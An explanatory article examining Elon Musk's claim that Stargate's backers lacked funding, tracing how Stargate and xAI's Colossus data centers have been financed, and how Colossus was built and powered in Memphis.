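# Elon Musk's doubts about Stargate's funding, and xAI's Colossus as a measure of how fast AI data centers can be built

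## Musk's claim that Stargate lacked the money, and Altman's replies

On the night of 21 January 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X, the social network he owns, that the companies behind Stargate "don't actually have the money." Stargate is a plan to invest up to $500 billion in US data centers for OpenAI. Musk wrote in a second post that SoftBank, the venture's lead investor, "has well under $10B secured," and added, "I have that on good authority." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied it the next morning. The two men have argued about each other's data centers ever since, while Musk's AI company, xAI, has been building very large ones in Memphis, Tennessee.

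### The companies and the terms

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Musk and Altman among its founders. SoftBank is a Japanese investment group led by Masayoshi Son, who made large gains on early stakes in Yahoo and Alibaba but lost heavily on the office company WeWork. Stargate's initial investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle (a database and cloud company), and MGX (an Abu Dhabi state fund for AI).

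Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, and its main product is the chatbot Grok. In 2024 the company turned a former Electrolux factory in Memphis into a data center, Colossus, in a reported 122 days. By May 2026 the site held roughly 220,000 GPUs, according to Fortune (2026). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and the business is now called SpaceXAI.

Developers train and run most AI models on chips called GPUs. Large data centers hold so many GPUs that the industry usually describes a site's size by its electrical capacity instead, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW). IT power is the capacity available to the computers alone. Facility power also includes what cooling and other equipment need, and is usually 20 to 50% higher, so a company can make the same site sound larger by quoting facility power.

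### The announcement and the posts

Donald Trump presented Stargate at the White House on Tuesday 21 January, his first full day back in office, with Altman, Son and Oracle's Larry Ellison beside him. He promised at least $500 billion of investment and, according to Just Security's record of his remarks, "over 100,000 American jobs almost immediately". Ellison said that ten data centers of 500,000 square feet each were already under construction in Abilene, Texas. A month earlier, Son had appeared with Trump to pledge $100 billion for the United States, and Trump had pressed him on the spot to make it $200 billion. At the Stargate announcement, Son said he had now come back with $500 billion.

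The partners were more careful on paper. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI and SoftBank wrote that the new company "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years", and then: "We will begin deploying $100 billion immediately." SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. The two companies also mentioned that they were still finalizing "definitive agreements", so they were promising to start on $100 billion before they had finished the contracts. (Some later accounts misdate all this. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the same text on the investor's own site, also bears the date 21 January, though in Tokyo it was already the 22nd.)

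Musk posted his doubts within hours, in reply to OpenAI's post about the venture. He named no source for the $10 billion and did not explain what he meant by "secured". Data Center Knowledge's *Musk, Altman Spar Over $100B AI Venture Hyped by Trump* (2025), a Bloomberg story, reports that he had used the same word in 2018, when he tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused him of fraud over that tweet, and he settled by paying $20 million and giving up Tesla's chairmanship.

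Altman replied twice on Wednesday. He first called Musk "the most inspiring entrepreneur of our time". Less than an hour later, according to The Hill's *Musk*, he denied Musk's claim, saying it was "wrong, as you surely know". He invited Musk to "come visit the first site already under way" and added that "what is great for the country isn't always what's optimal for your companies". Altman hoped Musk would mostly put the country first in his new government role.

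The invitation did not really answer the claim. Construction in Abilene showed that somebody was paying for a first phase, but the plans for that site were older than Stargate. Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI data centers, had publicly described its early phases four months before the White House event. In *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* (2025), they judged the two men "both right to some extent", because SoftBank had nowhere near enough money for the whole cluster, yet the cluster was being built. They considered only the first phase certain, and it accounted for just part of the $100 billion.

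### How others answered

People close to the project anonymously disputed Musk's figure. One told CNBC that his post about SoftBank was "far off base" and was prompted by his bad relations with Altman, according to NBC DFW's *Musk undercuts Trump on Stargate AI investment announcement*. Another told The Hill that SoftBank was ready to deploy $100 billion immediately, and that this sum combined equity from the founding partners with money from co-investors, outside lenders and other sources. This second claim is much weaker than it first sounds, because SoftBank could have been ready to lead a $100 billion financing while holding less than $10 billion of firm funding for it.

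Other anonymous sources supported Musk's claim. Gizmodo cited a Financial Times report in which one person said the partners "don't have the money committed" and another said the intent was real but the details were missing. Gizmodo pointed out that nobody knew who these people were and that Musk had been saying exactly the same thing. It is hard to give either set of sources much more weight than the other.

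At Davos, CNBC asked Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, about Musk's posts. Microsoft was one of Stargate's technology partners and a longtime backer of OpenAI. "I'm not particularly in the details of what they're investing," Nadella said. "Look, all I know is I'm good for my $80 billion." He meant Microsoft's own spending on data centers for its Azure cloud, announced earlier that month, so his answer didn't show whether Stargate had its funding. Musk reposted the clip and wrote, "On the other hand, Satya definitely does have the money" (Pringle, 2025, *Satya Nadella says he's 'good for $80 billion'*). Nadella replied that all this money was for building useful things and "not about hyping AI".

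Reporters asked Trump on Thursday whether Musk's criticism bothered him, and he said it did not: "He hates one of the people in the deal" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk's criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan*). Trump was less sure about the money than his press secretary, who had told Americans to take Trump's word and the executives' word for it. "I don't know if they do," he said, "but you know they're putting up the money" (Axios, 2025, *Musk vs. Altman (and Trump)*).

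### What each man stood to gain

Musk had left OpenAI in 2018 after its other leaders refused to let him take control. He sued the company and Altman in early 2024, dropped the case, and sued again that August. The Journal's *Musk clashes with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reports that by January 2025 he was asking a federal court to stop OpenAI from becoming more fully a for-profit business, with a hearing due in February. He had also raised billions of dollars for xAI the year before, and anything that made investors wary of OpenAI's plans could help xAI. He was also advising the president whose announcement he was undercutting. He had spent $270 million on the 2024 campaign and was running the administration's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency. That post could have given him good information about Stargate, but it also gave his doubts more weight than a competitor's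 would normally have.

Altman needed investors to believe in the plan. OpenAI was losing money, and SoftBank was becoming one of its main sources of capital. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* puts the group's investments since September 2024 at $2.2 billion and sets out further ones. If SoftBank was short of cash, OpenAI's other funding was in doubt as well as Stargate's. Altman's appeal to the national interest also looks weaker because, as The Decoder observed, Stargate would serve OpenAI alone. He was scolding Musk for putting business before country while directing billions of dollars of computing to his own firm.

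These interests are a reason to check what both men said against the accounts. They do not settle who was right.

### The quarrel after January 2025

In February 2025 Musk led a group of investors that offered to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion, and OpenAI turned them down. *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the bid as part of a longer feud. Success would have given Musk the company that was to run Stargate and be its only customer, though the offer was not about data centers. A few months later The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had lobbied officials to block a Stargate deal abroad unless it included xAI. Altman then said on OpenAI's podcast that he had been wrong to think Musk would not use government power against competitors.

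By September 2025, Musk and Altman were competing over the size of their planned data centers. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more US sites, which they said would bring Stargate to nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and over $400 billion of investment within three years, ahead of schedule (SoftBank, 2025). Musk replied that xAI would be the first to reach 10 GW, and then 100 GW, according to the Natural20 newsletter *So Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI*. Neither side had close to 10 GW running at the time.

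Musk came nearest to claiming vindication in February 2026, after The Information reported that the joint venture had hired no staff and was not building OpenAI's data centers, and that OpenAI and SoftBank had clashed over where to build and who should control the sites. "Hardware is hard," Musk wrote, and in a second post, "Those who have tried to do so at scale will understand," as quoted by Asianet Newsable. The Decoder, citing the same report, wrote that OpenAI had tried to build data centers by itself and failed to find the financing. This supports a general doubt about whether OpenAI could pay for its plans, but has little bearing on how much SoftBank had secured thirteen months earlier. By the time of the report, OpenAI was also getting much of its computing through separate deals with Oracle and others.

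Altman also criticized Musk's plan to put data centers in orbit, calling it "ridiculous" at a summit in India that same month. In July 2026, a month after SpaceX sold its shares to the public, he accused Musk of selling stock-market investors on "short-term space datacenters". Musk replied, "We start flying them next year." Each man was now telling investors that the other could not deliver, and OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a share sale. In May, a jury had thrown out Musk's lawsuit because he had brought it too late, and he said he would appeal.

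The most recent exchange, in November 2026, partly reversed the original argument. At an event on 16 November, Altman warned that many chip suppliers were planning around the same few buyers (Duprey, 2026, *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*). He said OpenAI could not buy every chip that every supplier meant to make, and did not need to. Musk responded on 18 November that SpaceX's forecasts assumed no sales of computing to OpenAI (EconoTimes, 2026, *SpaceX Outlook Assumes No Future Compute Sales to OpenAI, Musk Says*). In a post that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reproduced (2026, *马斯克“怒怼”奥尔特曼*), he added that if OpenAI's demand was not growing fast, something was wrong with its products. Musk's interest had changed since January 2025. SpaceX now earns more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI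 compute to Anthropic and Google*), so he profits when people expect demand to keep rising.

### Three claims in one

Musk's two short posts can be read in at least three ways, and the evidence for each is different. Here, secured funding means cash in hand or financing that lenders or investors are contractually bound to provide. A commitment means a stated intention or a contract to spend in future, which may not have financing yet.

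Read most narrowly, Musk's claim was about the funding SoftBank had secured as of 21 January 2025. If he meant the group's cash, "well under $10B" was false, because SoftBank had 3.8 trillion yen, about $25 billion, at the end of September 2024. Data Center Knowledge noted that SoftBank also owned about 90% of the chip designer Arm, then worth some $160 billion. It could sell those shares or borrow against them. But a company needs its cash for other things too, and Musk may have meant money that SoftBank had already committed to Stargate by contract. In that case his number could have been correct, and neither Altman nor SoftBank published a figure that would refute it.

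Musk's claim can also be read more broadly, as a claim about the first $100 billion. The Information reported that SoftBank and OpenAI each planned to contribute $19 billion, and Oracle and MGX about $7 billion each, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk bashes Trump-backed $500 billion AI mega project*. That makes $52 billion of equity and leaves $48 billion to come from limited partners and lenders. Some of the equity also still had to be raised, since OpenAI was running at a loss and Oracle had only about $11 billion in cash and securities. Testing this reading requires finding out when the planned contributions became binding and how much of the $100 billion they covered.

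The full $500 billion averages $125 billion a year over four years, more than one and a half times what Microsoft was spending. Nobody had that much in January 2025, and the partners did not plan to raise it all in advance. SoftBank (2025) explained in its annual report that it expected each project to raise its own financing from outside investors, which would keep SoftBank's contribution small relative to the total. Builders of power stations and pipelines often work this way, and Musk's claim that the partners "don't actually have the money" would apply to almost any of them on the first day. Funding the $500 billion therefore depended on whether outside lenders and investors committed money as the sites went ahead, and on whose credit backed the financing.

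## How Stargate and Colossus have been paid for

Few companies pay for a large data center out of their own cash. Usually a developer, which will own the building, finds land and a power supply and signs a tenant to a lease of ten to twenty years. The developer covers part of the cost with equity, meaning its own and its shareholders' money, and borrows the rest, using the lease to show lenders that it can repay them. Once the building opens, the tenant's rent covers the interest and slowly repays the loan. The chips are usually financed separately because they go out of date in a few years, while the building lasts for decades.

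Suppose a building costs $10 billion, and the developer puts in only $2 billion and borrows the other $8 billion for 20 years at 7%. Equal yearly repayments come to about $755 million, so a yearly rent of $1 billion after running costs leaves the developer $245 million. If the tenant goes bankrupt, the developer still owes the $755 million a year and must quickly find another tenant. The plan can also fail earlier, if lenders doubt the tenant. They may want 10% interest, which raises the repayments to about $940 million and leaves the developer only $60 million. They may also ask for more equity or refuse to lend. The developer can then look for another company with better credit to guarantee the rent, the debt or the value of the building.

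### SoftBank's cash and credit in January 2025

SoftBank published its accounts to the end of December three weeks after Musk's posts. Its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto (2025), in *SoftBank Group Earnings*, gave a cash position of 5 trillion yen, roughly $32 billion. SoftBank's net debt was 12.9% of the value of its holdings, and its own limit for normal times was 25%, so it also had room to borrow. SoftBank Group's *Earnings Results for Q3 FY2024* (2025) lists the credit it had not yet used: a bank line of $5.465 billion plus 35.6 billion yen, and a further $5 billion on a loan secured by its Arm shares. That is about $10.7 billion of unused credit. (The cash position may already include the bank line, so adding the two could count it twice.)

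But SoftBank listed no loan or reserve for Stargate in either document, and it had other plans for its money. *SoftBank posts $2.4b Q3 loss as Vision Fund valuations drop*, a Reuters story on DealStreetAsia, put its commitment to Stargate at $15 billion, down from the $19 billion The Information had reported earlier. SoftBank was also discussing an investment in OpenAI that press reports now put at $40 billion, some of which would come from other investors. It could not fund both from $32 billion, especially since its policy was to keep enough cash to cover two years of bond repayments. In February, Goto was still looking to set up project financing for Stargate, according to Mobile World Live. So Musk's figure was quite possibly right, but only as a statement about money tied to Stargate by contract.

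### What SoftBank has raised and spent since

SoftBank has put far more money into OpenAI's shares than directly into data centers. SoftBank Group records a further $30 billion invested in OpenAI during 2025, and Kaohoon International's *SoftBank Delivers Robust Q2 Earnings* reported that $22.5 billion of this was due in December. To help pay for it, SoftBank sold its whole stake in the chipmaker Nvidia for $5.83 billion that October, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). By the end of September 2026, it had invested $54.6 billion of a planned $64.6 billion, according to 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026). SoftBank has spent this money, but OpenAI can use it for salaries as well as rent, so not all of it should be counted as funding for Stargate.

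SoftBank raised $56.5 billion between July and September 2026, its most in any quarter, according to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), which draws on Reuters. About $33 billion of that came from $11.87 billion of term loans, $10 billion of dollar bonds, 1 trillion yen of yen bonds, and another $5 billion on the Arm loan. That loan is now about $25 billion, up from $8.5 billion at the end of 2024. SoftBank's financing costs more than doubled to 462 billion yen for the quarter, and it had a net loss of 1.1 trillion yen, or about $7 billion. Wilkins (2026), in *SoftBank Loses $7 Billion*, describes SoftBank's September sale of junk bonds (bonds that rating agencies consider risky) as the largest by any company.

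All of this financing is signed, and it totals several times the sum Musk said SoftBank lacked. It also leaves SoftBank heavily exposed to OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI* (2026) noted in May that gains on OpenAI had outweighed weak results elsewhere in the group. If OpenAI's value fell, SoftBank would have less to borrow against when OpenAI most needed its help.

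SoftBank has already wasted some of the money, losing $3.7 billion in the same quarter on power equipment for American data centers after it changed its plans. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026) breaks this down into 457 billion yen of nonrefundable advances and 140.2 billion yen of contract changes and settlements. Goto said SoftBank had ordered before settling its specifications because competition for generators was fierce, and SoftBank hopes to recover up to $2.1 billion through later purchases. It first linked part of the loss to its Ohio project, then said the next day that the loss had nothing to do with Ohio, as 东方财富网's *软银称37亿美元减记与美国俄亥俄州数据中心项目无关* (2026) reported. Days before these results, SoftBank had denied a new claim by Musk that it was defaulting (Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas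 turbine orders*). Canceling the orders at a loss was not a default, and SoftBank evidently still had willing lenders, since it had just raised $56.5 billion.

### Abilene and Oracle's credit

The first Stargate site depended much less on SoftBank. Crusoe, the developer in Abilene, announced in May 2025 that it and its partners had raised a total of $15 billion in debt and equity for the site. The Financial Times reported that month that JPMorgan had lent $9.6 billion of this, that Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl had put in about $5 billion in cash, and that Oracle had leased the site for 15 years. Oracle planned to spend about $40 billion on Nvidia chips for the site and rent the computing power to OpenAI. JPMorgan was therefore relying on rent from Oracle, which was relying on rent from OpenAI.

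This arrangement moved much of the risk onto Oracle, which has had to borrow heavily. It sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025. In February 2026 it announced plans to raise $45 to $50 billion that year, through debt and new shares, to build for customers including OpenAI and xAI.

The building finance and planned chip purchase for Abilene add up to about $55 billion, more than half of the first $100 billion that Musk doubted, but lenders and Oracle were to supply most of it. SoftBank's joint venture with OpenAI was much further behind. At SoftBank's earnings briefing in February 2026, a questioner who understood that the venture had committed $100 billion to 1.5 GW of data centers asked how much would be debt. Goto replied that the details were not settled and that the debt structure was still to be discussed (SoftBank Group). A year after the partners had promised to begin deploying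 $100 billion "immediately", they had not yet arranged the loans for that project. Musk was right that the $100 billion was not secured when they announced it, though work in Abilene was already under way.

### The Ohio lease

In August 2026 OpenAI became the tenant of a much larger site, without Oracle as an intermediary. SB Energy, a developer majority-owned by SoftBank, will build and run a campus at a former uranium-enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio, and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. (Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gives ten years, but OpenAI and Nvidia give 20.) According to OpenAI (2026), the company will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available, and the development depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028 and construction to continue through 2032.

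Reports give different sizes for the project because they measure different things. SB Energy and SoftBank plan at least 10 GW of new electricity generation to support 8 GW of IT power, all of which OpenAI has leased. Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 GW of IT power and has an option to back the remaining 3.75 GW (NVIDIA, 2026). The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* describes draft terms under which Nvidia would at first have backed half of a 10 GW project, which is probably where the 5 GW figure comes from.

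Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Some reports give $3 billion, which seems to include a second $1.5 billion when SB Energy sells shares to the public. Bankers were working on that sale as early as September, but in November SB Energy was still only planning it. The sale would raise $5 to $7 billion, according to The Free Press Journal. The gas plants will cost about $33 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The US government will own them and Japan will finance them under a trade deal, so the sponsors don't have to raise that money.

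### What Nvidia has guaranteed

Nvidia has promised to pay up to $105 billion under a residual value guarantee, which assures the owner of a finished building that it will be worth a minimum amount. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*, Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. SB Energy must first try to let the building again at the same price and, if that fails, to sell it. Nvidia then covers any remaining shortfall. For example, if the guaranteed value were $10 billion and a new tenant's lease were worth $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. Nvidia can also take over the lease, or wait for up to a year while covering the project's costs.

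OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, though this promise is worth little if OpenAI is insolvent. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. Nvidia's finance chief expects the first part of the guarantee to take effect in fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028 (Jon Peddie Research). Before this deal, Nvidia's maximum exposure from similar guarantees for other data centers totaled $3.5 billion.

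The guarantee does not cover unfinished buildings, so construction lenders must still accept the risk that SB Energy runs late or never gets its power. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* notes that SB Energy still has to finance each phase. The $105 billion is a signed but conditional promise to cover a loss, so it is not part of the money already raised for Stargate.

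In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Nvidia explained why OpenAI needed help, writing that many leading AI labs "are growing faster than their balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". Cloud companies with strong credit can secure their own sites, but a lab with fast-growing revenue and no long record of paying its debts often cannot. The State of AI pointed out that Nvidia left the $105 billion figure out of this explanation and disclosed it in a securities filing.

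Someone who agrees with Musk could cite this deal as evidence. Nineteen months after Altman called him wrong, OpenAI's promise to pay rent was not enough for the project, and Nvidia, which wanted to sell OpenAI chips, had to lend its credit. Nvidia's shareholders were nervous too. Its shares fell on the news that it had discussed guaranteeing about $250 billion, and it cut the sum by more than half (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). Mitch Ashley, an analyst at The Futurum Group, said that companies were now planning around "capacity nobody has committed to funding" (Techstrong.it). Critics also call the deal circular, because Nvidia supports a customer that will then buy its products. Nvidia has also discussed financing OpenAI's chip purchases for the site.

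Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the deal isn't circular because OpenAI will pay the lease. That is true as long as OpenAI can pay, but the guarantee is there in case it can't. A better defense is that guarantees are a common way to finance construction. Google gave similar support to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in July, and Morningstar's *Nvidia* expected such backing to let Nvidia sell more equipment. On this view, the Ohio deal counts against Musk's doubts, because the partners never needed the money in hand and have found a strong company to back them.

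The deal supports Musk's doubt about OpenAI's credit more than his suggestion that the money would not come. It shows that OpenAI could not finance a site this large on its own credit, but that someone else was willing to help finance about half of it.

### Whether OpenAI can pay the rent

Everything then depends on OpenAI's income, which is growing quickly but does not yet cover its costs. The Next Web reported in November that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. In December, Fortune cited a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion and had barely changed in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. OpenAI expects to pay the rent from revenue and money from investors, so for now its landlords depend partly on its next funding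 round.

The rent on the buildings is probably easier to pay for than the chips, which cost far more. Spread over 20 years, $105 billion is a little over $5 billion a year, though the full rent is presumably higher because Nvidia covers only part of what OpenAI owes. Nvidia expects $150 to $200 billion of revenue from each generation of its systems in the first 4.25 GW, three or four times OpenAI's current annual revenue. It estimates total spending at $50 to $60 billion per gigawatt, so all 8 GW would cost $400 to $480 billion. This one campus could use nearly all of the $500 billion that the partners announced for Stargate in 2025, and most of that sum has no financing yet.

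The planned schedule has also lengthened. In March 2026 the Department of Energy projected four years of construction in Ohio, but by August OpenAI was projecting six. The current permit application is for a gas plant that would supply about 2 GW of the planned 9.2 GW, and in July Ohio's environmental agency found a water-quality filing incomplete. None of this is unusual for a project of this size, but delay is expensive for a developer that has borrowed, because interest builds up while no tenant is paying rent.

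### How Musk has paid for Memphis

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, reports capital spending on AI of $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a total of $20.4 billion in fifteen months. The prospectus restates SpaceX's past accounts to include xAI, so the figures cover spending from before the two companies merged. Unlike Stargate's announced totals, they are a record of money spent.

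Musk did not have all the money on hand either. xAI leases some of its equipment through Valor, an investment firm that has long backed him, so it doesn't have to pay the full price of the chips upfront. SpaceX also took out a bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term funding. Stargate's partners use much the same methods. The main difference is that xAI built first and found outside tenants afterward, while OpenAI's partners wanted a tenant before they borrowed.

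Those tenants, Anthropic and Google, now pay $1.25 billion and $920 million a month respectively, or about $26 billion a year together. At the pace of early 2026, SpaceX was spending about $31 billion a year on AI equipment, so the rent would cover most of that before power, staff and other running costs. However, Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice, so by the test applied to SoftBank, only about three months of its rent, or $3.75 billion, is secured at any time. OpenAI's lease in Ohio binds it for 20 years, but lenders doubt that it can pay. A bank would probably be uneasy about lending against either contract alone. Unlike OpenAI's landlords, SpaceX can cover a shortfall with money from its rocket and satellite businesses and its shareholders.

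### What a megawatt costs

Some reports put the cost of Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, which would make it very cheap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, estimates $35.8 billion for 946 MW, or about $38 million per megawatt, which is 14 times as much. Confusion between IT power and facility power could explain a difference of 20 to 50%, but not one this large.

The lower figure, $2.7 million per megawatt, almost certainly leaves out the chips. Nvidia's forecast for Ohio works out to $35 to $47 million per megawatt for its systems alone, and its estimate for everything is $50 to $60 million. At $2.7 million per megawatt, all of Colossus 2 would cost about $2.6 billion, an eighth of what SpaceX spent on AI equipment in those fifteen months. The figure looks low even for a building without computers, since the $15 billion raised for Abilene's planned 1.2 GW comes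 to about $12.5 million per megawatt. The lower figure may cover only part of the construction, or reflect savings from reusing a warehouse and renting generators.

Epoch AI's figure is therefore a much better one to compare with Stargate, though it is an outside estimate. It is well above the $20.4 billion that SpaceX had spent on AI by March 2026. Leased equipment and later spending may each explain part of the gap. At $38 million per megawatt, the 10 GW that Musk promised in September 2025 would cost about $380 billion, and he has not shown that he has secured that money either.

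## How xAI built Colossus in 122 days, and what that figure counts

When Musk questioned Stargate's funding in January 2025, xAI had already been training models at Colossus for several months. The Information reported that the speed of the build had alarmed competitors, including leaders at OpenAI, and that employees of another data center company flew over the site in a propeller plane to photograph it. xAI says the build took 122 days. That is very fast by any count, but it is hard to establish which days xAI included, and some of the slowest work came afterward.

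### An empty factory and a private deal

Suppliers first told Musk that the data center would take 18 to 24 months. xAI decided to do the work itself because at that pace "losing is a certainty," Musk said in February 2025, according to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer*. SpaceX's prospectus gives a similar benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data center on undeveloped land. That figure is not outlandish, although Musk benefits from a slow benchmark.

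xAI saved time first by not putting up a building. It looked for a vacant factory in good condition and found the Electrolux plant. The 785,000-square-foot building dated only from 2013, and Electrolux had used it until 2022, according to CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center*. A real estate firm, Phoenix Investors, bought it in late 2023 and had leased it to xAI by March 2024, as Ritter and Kirk (2025), in *Former Electrolux facility to house one of the world's largest supercomputers*, report. xAI therefore started with foundations, walls, a roof and industrial zoning. It is hard to put a number of days on each shortcut, but this one probably saved the most.

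Musk also chose Memphis quickly. Ted Townsend, who runs the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, pitched the city to him by video on 10 March 2024 (Daily Memphian's *Behind the Musk deal* (2024)). Musk took roughly a week to decide, Townsend told Forbes. Forbes' *Inside Elon Musk's mad dash to build a giant xAI supercomputer* (2024) describes negotiations under nondisclosure agreements between Musk's team, the chamber, local utilities and contractors. City council members complained that this had sidelined them, and Michigan Public (2024) reported that some learned of the project the night before the announcement or the same day. The chamber later set up a five-person team to give xAI what it called "round-the-clock concierge service", according to ProPublica.

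An open approval process could easily have taken months. xAI avoided most of that wait, and the public argued about the project while contractors were already working. Musk also wanted direct control of construction. In July 2024 he confirmed that xAI would build its own data center instead of having Oracle do it, because "our fate depends on being the fastest by far" (Peers, in *Oracle Loses Out to Musk’s Impatience*).

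### Chips, racks and the first 19 days

xAI also needed GPUs for the finished hall, and in 2024 Microsoft, Google and Amazon were competing for the same Nvidia chips. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus* that xAI had a head start because Musk let it take chips from Tesla's supply. Few other startups could have obtained chips this way. Tesla's shareholders had reason to object, since Tesla had arranged to get the chips for itself.

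The best description of the equipment is Kennedy's (2024) *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*. Supermicro, which supplied about half the racks, paid for the article, and Musk's team approved the visit, so the article is reliable on the hardware but unlikely to dwell on problems. Each rack holds eight servers with eight GPUs apiece. Pumps at the bottom push liquid past the chips, and a radiator in the rear door removes the remaining heat from the air. The racks therefore hardly warm the room, so xAI did not have to install huge air handlers in the old factory. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes filling an industrial shell with standard racks as a repeatable method.

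xAI chose a fast form of Ethernet, the technology used in ordinary office networks. Each server has nine links, so 12,500 servers need more than 110,000 connections, and crews had to cut each fiber to length and label it. xAI divided the GPUs among four halls of 25,000 each, which probably let some crews install racks in one hall while others laid pipes and power cables in the next. Kennedy credits "a surge of experts" from different companies working together, which saves time but is expensive.

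According to Jon Peddie Research, Nvidia says training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. This shows how little assembly the racks needed on site, but it does not show that xAI installed all 100,000 GPUs in that time. At 64 GPUs a rack, the cluster needed about 1,560 racks, and installing them all in 19 days would have meant about 82 a day. A company can start training on the first few thousand GPUs and add the rest later.

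### The second 100,000 GPUs

xAI says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it then doubled the site to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. It already had the building, the crews and a tested rack design, so a faster second phase is believable. The dates are less clear. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis* gives 100,000 GPUs on 3 September 2024 and 200,000 on 4 December, exactly 92 days later. But a Reuters story about an announcement made that same day still gave the total as 100,000 (Slashdot's *Elon Musk's xAI Plans Massive Expansion of AI Supercomputer in Memphis*).

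xAI's own timeline puts the doubling in February 2025, "276 days from groundbreak". The two phases add up to only 214 days, which leaves 62 unexplained. xAI may have paused between phases, or it may have started counting the second phase only when installation began. By 20 February the factory did hold more than 200,000 chips, according to Daily Memphian's *Here’s what xAI could use 552 acres for* (2025).

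### Where the electricity came from

xAI could fill the factory much faster than the grid could supply it. In July 2024 the site had only 8 MW of grid power, and the existing substation, which steps down high-voltage electricity for local use, could deliver at most 50 MW. These figures come from Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers. xAI had asked for 150 MW. SpaceX gives 130 MW for the first cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 1.3 kilowatts per GPU.

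To avoid waiting, xAI brought in mobile gas generators, which began to arrive in June 2024 according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. xAI later added larger gas turbines of about 16 MW each. It also installed Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers. Thousands of GPUs start and stop calculating together, so the site's power demand jumps and drops within milliseconds. Kennedy reports that the Megapacks absorbed those swings.

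xAI also paid for a new substation. One newsletter, *The Factory That Changed Everything*, puts its construction at 97 days, against the 12 to 18 months the utility would have needed. The substation began supplying 150 MW on 1 May 2025. Only then did the chamber announce "full operational capability" for the first phase, in the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). The second phase was to keep running on turbines until another substation opened that fall. By May 2026, Cleanview believed from satellite images that the site had its full 300 MW from the grid, with 12 turbines still in place.

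xAI could not avoid every delay by spending heavily and working urgently. In January 2025, when it was planning a much larger expansion, Doug McGowan, the head of the city's utility, warned the council that the expansion might need new infrastructure first. He called this "a physics problem, not a political problem" (Fortune (2025)).

### The turbines and their permits

xAI began running the turbines without applying for an air permit. County officials said that an exemption allowed this for up to 364 days, according to Fortune (2025). The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal nonprofit, disputed that any such exemption applied. It counted 35 turbines at the site in March 2025 (CoStar News). On 17 June the civil rights group NAACP and an environmental group announced that they intended to sue. By then a year had passed since the first generators arrived, so any machine that had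 been there from the start was at or near the limit even on the officials' reading.

In July 2025 Shelby County granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The permit let xAI keep operating but covered fewer than half the turbines SELC had counted. The chamber had said in May that xAI was already removing many of the others. The permit did not settle whether xAI had broken the law during the previous year. The same groups later sued over xAI's turbines in Mississippi.

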